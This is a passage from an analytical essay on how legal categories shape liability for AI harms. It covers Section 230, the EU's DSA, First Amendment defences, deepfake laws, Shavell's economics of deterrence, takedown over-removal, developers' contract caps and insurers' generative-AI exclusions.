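Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) reports that Seeborg dismissed the Bouck investors' case in June. The investors had overcome Meta's Section 230 defence by arguing that Meta helped to write the false statements. But Seeborg reasoned that if it had, and the statements persuaded people to buy shares, the case was really about securities fraud, and a federal law barred the investors from bringing it under state law.

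### The intellectual property exception

Section 230 does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property". A website can therefore be liable for a user's copyright infringement, subject to the notice-and-takedown rules. Courts disagree about whether the exception also covers state publicity rights.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), an adult magazine sued companies that hosted or processed payments for sites showing its pictures without permission. Many of the models had transferred their publicity rights to the magazine. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Section 230's exception for intellectual property covers only federal rights, so the publicity claim, which was based on state law, failed. State laws vary widely, and the judges thought that exposing websites to all of them would defeat Congress's purpose.

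*Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) reached the opposite result. A shop's security camera had photographed Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia television presenter, and the picture later appeared in a dating advert on Facebook. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, held by two votes to one that her claim under that state's publicity statute could proceed. Section 230's intellectual property exception refers to "any" intellectual property law, while other parts of the section specify federal or state law when they mean only one.

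The Third Circuit reads the text more accurately, while the Ninth Circuit's concern about 50 different state laws is practical. But *Hepp* would do little to help the person in case A. The majority treated Hepp's right as intellectual property because the Pennsylvania statute protects the commercial value of a likeness, and a private person's likeness may have no commercial value. A claim based on privacy or humiliation is even harder to describe as intellectual property. Whether likeness is classed as property or dignity, which seemed mostly theoretical in Denmark, can therefore decide an American case.

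The NO FAKES Act would exempt claims under the right it creates from Section 230 immunity by declaring itself a law pertaining to intellectual property. Because the Act would be federal law, the exemption would apply even in the Ninth Circuit, which limits it to federal intellectual property claims. Courts would still disagree about whether state-law claims are exempt.

### Design and consumer claims

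A claimant can also avoid Section 230 by suing over the company's own conduct. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents blamed a fatal car crash on a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because it concerned Snap's design and did not depend on anything a user had posted.

Framing a claim around a platform's design does not guarantee success. Victims of a 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo sued social media companies, alleging that addictive platforms had exposed the gunman to racist content. New York's highest court dismissed all the claims in November 2026. It held that Section 230 barred the claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan, and that the design choices of Meta, Google and Reddit were not the legal cause of the shooting because the gunman's acts were too extraordinary. *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for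 Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) notes that the court left open claims by users directly harmed by an addictive design.

Consumer law works in a similar way. In an opinion reproduced in Meta's *Appendix to Extension Application* (2026), Massachusetts's highest court held that Section 230 does not bar the state's claims against Meta. But Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a claim that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe despite scam apps. The claimants may try again, but the ruling suggests that calling a claim "false advertising" is not enough if the harm comes from other people's apps. An AI developer would find that defence harder to use, because its own product produces the dangerous answers.

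The immunity also protects a company less if the company has to go through a trial before an appeals court will consider it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a company can't appeal immediately when a judge rejects its Section 230 defence. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that this will make lawsuits longer and more expensive. Massachusetts allows such appeals in its own courts.

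### The European exemption

A host's immunity under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), unlike its immunity under Section 230, depends on what it knows. A host loses its protection from damages claims if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent and does not act promptly. A website that ignored a clear complaint about a user's defamatory post could therefore be liable in the EU but not in the United States. Courts can order a host to stop a violation even when it is immune from damages.

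The DSA's exemption covers information stored at a user's request. Its introductory notes exclude information that the service itself provides, so a court that agrees with the Munich judges that an AI answer is Google's own content should refuse the exemption. A court that sees an AI summary as a way of presenting other people's content, as the Berlin judges did, might be more willing to apply it.

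The label matters less in the EU than in the United States because the EU's hosting exemption applies to most kinds of liability. Data protection is an important exception. In *Russmedia* (2025), somebody had posted an advert on a Romanian online marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had copied it. The EU's Court of Justice held that the marketplace could not use the hosting exemption to escape its own duties under the GDPR. The person in case A could make a similar argument against a website that published the fake video.

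### Is chatbot output speech?

The First Amendment defence does not depend on who supplied the content. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), filed in Garcia's case, argues that a chatbot's answers carry the developer's own expression because developers make expressive decisions when they train and adjust a model to produce the answers they want.

The other argument is that a chatbot's user might have a right to receive its answers, whether or not a machine can speak. In 1965 the Supreme Court relied on a similar right of American readers when it struck down a restriction on receiving communist propaganda by post from abroad. Judge Conway agreed that Character.AI could assert its users' rights, as Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* explains, but she was not ready to decide that the output was speech.

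Barthold (2026) also argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that if AI output is not speech, the government could decide what AI is allowed to tell people. This is a serious concern with political questions, where a state could punish a developer because its chatbot criticised the governor.

The argument based on users' rights seems stronger, because it does not require a court to find a human message in a sentence that nobody at the company has seen. It also avoids the contradiction of a developer calling an answer its own expression while claiming Section 230 immunity on the ground that somebody else provided it. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression and therefore fell outside Section 230.

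People who want to hold developers liable reply that many design choices are conduct rather than speech. An age check or a reminder to take a break applies whatever the chatbot writes, and courts generally use a less strict test for rules that don't depend on what is said. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on sexual websites, although that ruling concerned material that states may already keep from children. A duty to stop a chatbot encouraging self-harm is harder to defend as a rule about conduct, because a court would have to read the chatbot's answers to tell whether the developer complied.

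*Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) argues that if chatbot output is protected speech, most tort claims over it would probably fail unless the claimant met the strict test for incitement, which requires speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. A program's intention would be difficult to prove. A widow is now arguing in a Florida federal court that free speech does not shield OpenAI from her suit over the Florida State University shooting (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

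### How each label meets the First Amendment

Protected speech can still lead to liability, but the limits differ between categories.

Defamation law already limits liability, mainly through its fault rules. Starbuck's theory of actual malice is unusual. He alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into its AI, and says he learned this from the chatbot. Claims Journal reports that Judge Adams called the theory "sensational" but refused to reject it before seeing any evidence. Internal documents would be better evidence for it than the chatbot's output.

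Courts try to protect art and commentary when deciding likeness claims. California's courts ask whether a work transforms a person's likeness or mainly copies it. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit rejected a soldier's right-of-publicity claim over the film *The Hurt Locker*, which he said was based on his life. Free speech is a good defence for a deepfake that places a politician in an obvious satire, but not for one that makes an actor appear to sell insurance.

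Product claims are most vulnerable to these defences when the alleged defect is what the chatbot wrote, a situation Judge Conway's ruling did not extend to. Consumer claims over misleading adverts largely avoid these defences, but an enforcer who argues that the chatbot's answers are unfair would face the same objections as a product claimant.

Statutes against deepfakes have to survive both defences. California required large platforms to block certain election deepfakes, and challengers including Elon Musk's X argued that the law violated the First Amendment and Section 230. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reports that a federal judge struck down the law in 2025. He relied on Section 230 and did not need to decide the free-speech question.

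Minnesota's nudification ban targets the tools, so xAI's challenge focuses on free speech. xAI argues that the ban covers too much lawful material, including shirtless men and an AI image of two well-known politicians as sumo wrestlers. Judge Frank denied xAI an injunction in September, but wrote in the order that the constitutional issues "deserve, and will receive, full consideration", according to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*. xAI has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

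### Cases A and B

The table shows the likely position under American law for a website that only hosts the fake sexual video (case A) and for the chatbot's developer (case B).

| Label | Case A: can the website use Section 230? | Case B: can the developer use Section 230? | Main free-speech limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | No | No copyright claim | Fair use |
| State publicity right | Yes in the Ninth Circuit; perhaps not in the Third | No likeness claim | Art, news and commentary |
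| Defamation | Yes | Probably not | Proof of falsity and fault |
| Product liability | Probably, if the harm comes from the user's video | Probably not | Ideas and expression |
| Consumer protection | Not for its own false promises, unless the claim really concerns users' content | Probably not | Little protection for misleading adverts |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Probably not against the removal duty | Does not apply | Images of public concern |
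| NO FAKES Act, if passed | No | Does not apply | Exceptions for news and satire, but not for sexual replicas |

In case A, the person who made the video cannot use Section 230, because they created it. It is less clear whether the AI tool's developer can. The user supplied the photograph and the request, but the model produced the image, so the user and the developer may each be responsible "in part". Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, says it does not protect chatbots like Grok (Gizmodo, *Section 230 Doesn't Cover Elon Musk's Ass*), but courts do not have to follow a legislator's later opinion. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) identifies a suit by three Tennessee teenagers against xAI as a possible test.

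How the tool was designed could matter a great deal. Two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies in November, alleging that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). If they prove this, xAI would struggle to describe Grok as a neutral tool that users abused.

The First Amendment is less of an obstacle in case A than in most deepfake cases, because a fake sexual video of a private person contributes little to public debate. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a law against sharing real intimate images without consent, largely because the law protected privacy. The maker of a deepfake could object that a fake reveals no private facts. A court would then have to decide whether the humiliation alone justifies restricting the video.

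In case B, defamation is the company's best label against both defences. The accusation came from the developer's own system, and the First Amendment allows liability for a false statement of fact if the company proves the required fault. Calling the same answer a defective product would not remove that requirement, since courts generally apply the constitutional limits on defamation whatever the claim is called.

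## How does each category change what developers do?

Economists study liability partly as a way to influence behaviour before anyone gets hurt. A defence that defeats a victim's claim therefore also removes one of the developer's reasons to prevent the harm. Liability's effect on AI developers depends on how many victims sue, what they can win and whether the developer can pay, and each legal category changes at least one of these.

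### Care and activity

Much of the standard theory comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. His survey *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) distinguishes the decision of how much care to take from the decision of how much of a risky activity to engage in. A developer can take more care by testing a chatbot for longer, and can reduce its activity by offering the chatbot to fewer people or for fewer purposes.

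In Shavell's notation, x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm. The best level of care minimises x + p(x)h, the combined cost of precautions and expected accidents. Under strict liability, a developer that pays for all the harm it causes bears this combined cost, so it chooses the best level to minimise its own costs. Under negligence, it chooses the same level because it owes nothing if it meets the court's standard of care, and meeting the standard is cheaper than paying for accidents.

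Even careful developers cause some accidents. They pay for these under strict liability but not under negligence, so a negligence rule can lead them to offer a risky product too widely.

Shavell also distinguishes victims who are customers from those who are strangers. Customers who know about a risk will pay less for the product, which gives the developer a reason to reduce the risk even without liability. The traveller in case C can cancel a subscription to an agent that books the wrong rooms. The person in the fake video and the company in case B have no such influence because they buy nothing from the developer, so liability matters more in cases A and B.

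### A $300,000 filter

Suppose a chatbot answers ten million queries a year, and ten of the answers each cause $50,000 of harm. A filter that costs $300,000 a year would prevent 80% of this harm, or $400,000, so it is worth buying. The table shows how much the filter would save the developer in damages, ignoring legal fees.

| Rule | Share of victims who sue | Saving to the developer | Does the filter pay? |
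|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, actual loss | 100% | $400,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, actual loss | 5% | $20,000 | No |
| Strict liability, $150,000 statutory damages | 5% | $60,000 | No |
| Strict liability, $150,000 statutory damages | 30% | $360,000 | Yes |
| Negligence, actual loss | 100% | $500,000 | Yes |
| Negligence, actual loss | 5% | $25,000 | No |
| Any rule, if a disclaimer defeats every claim | Any | $0 | No |

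If 5% of victims sue, the developer faces about one lawsuit every two years, and paying damages is much cheaper than buying the filter. When damages only compensate for actual loss, the filter saves money only if more than 75% of victims sue. Statutory damages of $150,000, the basic sum in the DEFIANCE Act, reduce that threshold to 25%.

A large fixed sum can also be too high. If every victim sued for $150,000, the developer would be willing to spend up to $1.2 million to prevent $400,000 of harm. Shavell warns that damages that exceed the harm lead to too much care and too little activity. But this assumes that the court has measured the harm correctly, and $50,000 may be far too low for someone in a fake sexual video.

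Suppose a court applying negligence decides that a reasonable developer would have bought the filter. Because the filter stops 80% of such harms, each of the ten victims could argue that it would probably have prevented their injury. A developer without the filter could therefore owe all ten victims a total of $500,000. A developer with the filter would owe nothing, even to the two people still harmed. Buying the filter therefore saves the developer money if more than 60% of victims would otherwise sue, a lower threshold than under strict liability. Fewer victims might sue, however, because they would need evidence about what the filter could do.

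In the same example, each additional million queries causes an average of $10,000 of harm even with the filter. Suppose a new feature would bring in a million queries and $6,000 of profit before any liability. A developer that pays for all harm would not launch it, but one that is liable only for carelessness would.

A disclaimer can remove the developer's financial reason to buy the filter. If a one-line warning defeated every claim, the developer could add it and save the $300,000 the filter costs. If the warning defeated only half the claims, the filter would save $200,000 under strict liability even if every victim sued, which is less than its cost. Mark Walters lost his defamation case against OpenAI partly because of the company's warnings.

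### Victims who do not sue

The 5% figure is invented, and nobody seems to know the real one. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits. The ratio of lawsuits to incidents is 35%, but this doesn't measure the share of victims who sue, because a single incident can harm thousands of people.

Shavell gives an example of how the cost of suing can undermine deterrence. A victim loses 100 but would have to spend 200 on a lawsuit. The injurer could spend 1 to cut the chance of the accident from 100% to 1%. Since the victim won't sue, the injurer spends nothing and the victim loses 100. If the victim were certain to sue, the injurer would take the precaution, and the total expected cost, including litigation, would be 4.

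This is an argument for public enforcement, and for awarding legal fees or fixed sums to victims with small losses. But people can also sue too much, since they ignore the costs their lawsuits impose on defendants and courts. Shavell suggests that people may sue too much over car accidents, because drivers already have good reasons to avoid a crash. Car accidents account for about half of American tort litigation.

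### Defendants who cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains why a developer with few assets may take too little care. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. A start-up with $200,000 would have little reason to distinguish between $500,000 of harm and $5 million. A negligence rule reduces this problem somewhat, because a developer who takes proper care isn't liable at all.

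Insurance can make more money available to victims, but people with few assets have less reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would go towards liability beyond what they could pay themselves. A legislature could make insurance compulsory. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that this tends to make people more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful if insurers cannot.

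Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that smaller AI companies face this problem. The largest developers can pay for most ordinary harms, but perhaps not for a catastrophe. OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has warned investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

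### What each label rewards

A developer will usually look for the cheapest way to avoid liability, which depends on the label.

| Legal category | What it mainly rewards | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright and likeness rights | Buying licences, recording consent and blocking unlicensed uses | The developer may not know whose rights are involved |
| Takedown rules | Fast removal after a complaint | Removing lawful material usually costs nothing |
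| Defamation | Warnings, where courts accept them, and blocking a falsehood after a complaint | The next false answer may concern someone else |
| Product liability | Redesign and testing | Many financial and reputational losses fall outside it |
| Consumer protection | Careful marketing | The company can change the advert and leave the product alone |
| Purpose-written statutes | Performing the listed duties | Similar harms may fall just outside the definition |

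The table is a simplification. For example, a consumer protection order can require changes to a product, and a negligence claim can require the same redesign as a product claim.

The legal categories can also give developers conflicting incentives. Product liability gives OpenAI a reason to add protections for teenagers, but when OpenAI advertised those protections as keeping teens "safe by default", Florida used the statement as evidence of deception. A larger warning may help a developer defend against an American defamation claim, but it cannot make a defective product safe under the EU's new Directive.

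### Do takedown rules lead to too much removal?

Suppose the $300,000 filter also blocked accurate answers worth $150,000 to users. Its total cost would be $450,000, more than the $400,000 of harm it prevents. A developer that had to pay for every harm might still buy it, because users would bear much of the loss from the missing answers. Platforms that receive takedown notices have a similar incentive to remove too much content.

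The best-known evidence concerns copyright. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) studied notices sent under the American takedown procedure. TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* reports that nearly 5% of the requests sent to Google did not target the supposedly infringing material, and another 24% raised other concerns, such as possible fair use. Google was then processing about two million requests a day. If the 5% rate applied to all of them, almost 100,000 a day would have targeted the wrong material.

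The Nova Southeastern University article *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the notices went mainly to Google and do not represent takedowns in general. A questionable request also does not always lead to a wrongful removal, since Google may have rejected some requests and some of the disputed uses may have been unlawful. The study is therefore good evidence that many notices are unreliable, but the 28% figure is not a rate of over-removal.

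The errors also varied with the sender. According to Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)*, the problems in automated notices were mostly with identifying the copyrighted work, while notices from smaller rightsholders more often had problems with the legal claim itself. Deepfake victims who write their own requests are more like the smaller rightsholders, but their claim is simpler than a copyright claim because a person can usually recognise their own face and knows whether they consented.

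Deliberately false notices may be a bigger concern. A politician could, for instance, report a genuine but embarrassing video as a fake. The TAKE IT DOWN Act limits this risk by covering only intimate images, but the NO FAKES Act would cover any realistic replica, so its penalties for false notices would be much more important.

Platforms also fail to remove some posts that they should, as the 2024 audit of X by Qiwei and colleagues showed. Weakening takedown rules to protect lawful posts could therefore leave more victims without help.

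### Character.AI and OpenAI

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It first limited these users to two hours a day, and the full ban took effect by 25 November. The company cited questions from regulators and in news reports about how such conversations affect teenagers, even when content filters work.

Lawsuits probably contributed. Megan Garcia's product claim, which partly concerned the missing age check, had survived a motion to dismiss in May. But in the weeks before the announcement, the FTC also demanded information about chatbots and children from Character.AI and six other companies, California enacted SB 243, and more families sued. The day before the announcement, two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The change looks like the redesign that product liability encourages,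 but it would also have reduced the company's exposure under every other legal category.

OpenAI announced its plan for parental controls on 26 August 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued, and introduced them in late September. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off some functions. OpenAI may alert them if it detects signs of acute distress. The company cited recent cases of people using ChatGPT during a crisis and did not present the controls as a response to legal liability. A company is unlikely to plan such a feature in a day, so the lawsuit may have affected the timing more than the decision to add the controls. They help only if a parent sets them up and the teenager uses the linked account.

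The legal category can affect whether such a change can be used against the company in court. American courts generally do not let claimants use a later safety improvement to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise delay improvements. But the California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this protection does not apply to strict product liability. The court doubted that a large manufacturer would leave a product unsafe just to keep such evidence from a jury, since that would expose it to many more lawsuits. Under this ruling, the Raines might be able to use the parental controls as evidence of a design defect but not of negligence.

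### Moving the risk to customers

Developers can also respond to liability by changing their contracts. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and that other large developers offer comparable terms. Intellectual property claims are an exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to cover customers against them, but not against claims for defamation, discrimination or bodily injury.

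Suppose a business pays a developer $4,000 a month for a model, and its chatbot causes two lawsuits that each cost $400,000. If one is a copyright claim that the developer has promised to cover, the developer pays. If the other is for defamation, the business can recover at most $48,000, a year's fees, from the developer and bears the remaining $352,000. The business then has a reason to supervise the chatbot more closely, but it cannot retrain the model. The developer can, but it has less reason to because its liability is limited.

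These terms bind only the parties to the contract, so the company in case B, which never agreed to them, could still sue the developer directly. CSIS defends the caps as a rational response to risks that nobody can yet price. A more commercial explanation for the copyright promise is that businesses might have refused to use the models without it. Customers apparently have less power to negotiate over the other risks because there are only a few leading developers.

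### Insurers' exclusions

Insurers have started to limit their exposure. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced three optional generative AI exclusions, available from January 2026. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which usually includes defamation and some privacy claims (Insurance Journal, 2026). Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third applies to separate product cover and excludes bodily injury and property damage.

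Insurers can therefore sort AI harms by legal category too. A business with only the second exclusion might still be covered if its chatbot's advice injured someone, but not if the chatbot defamed them. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the same loss can fall under cyber, professional, media or other insurance depending on how people describe it. The legal category a victim chooses may therefore affect whether an insurer pays. The paper relied mainly on insurers' public materials, which do not show how an insurer would handle a particular claim.

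Verisk says its exclusions are meant to give insurers flexibility over a new risk. Joe Lam, who helped write them, told Insurance Journal that insurers might otherwise refuse to cover some customers at all. CSIS infers that insurers are also reacting to the growing number of lawsuits, whose cost is hard to predict. Its examples range from C$812 in a case over Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement.

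It is unclear how many insurance policies have changed. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators approved over 80% of requests. The insurance agents' association Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026) gives an approval rate of just over 41% for the first months of the year, with under 1% rejected. The two figures may count different filings, and many of those in the Big "I" figure may still have been pending. An insurer can get approval for an exclusion without using it. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to apply its own.

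The exclusions could make businesses more careful, because they would pay for AI mistakes themselves. Some might stop using AI even where it does more good than harm. Others may be unable to compensate the people they harm, which is the problem Shavell describes. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if exclusions are too broad.

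Insurance could improve safety if insurers checked how businesses use AI and charged careful ones less. A few have begun to do this. Munich Re, for instance, evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance. But a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's market found that insurers collect little information about their customers' use of AI. CSIS also cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers had competed more on price and breadth of cover than on making customers improve their security.

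### Can anyone isolate the effect of the label?

No published study appears to isolate how a legal category changes AI developers' behaviour. Shavell's survey is mainly theoretical, and Character.AI and OpenAI made their changes while facing several kinds of legal and public pressure. The ideal study would compare similar developers that faced the same harm under different laws, but this is difficult because large developers often offer much the same product everywhere.

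The audit of X comes closest to answering this question because it compared two reporting routes, but it measured how a platform handled complaints, not how a developer designed a model. Contract terms are another clue, since the same developers accept copyright risk but refuse defamation risk. The law could explain that difference, but so could customers' demands or developers' views about which losses they could control.
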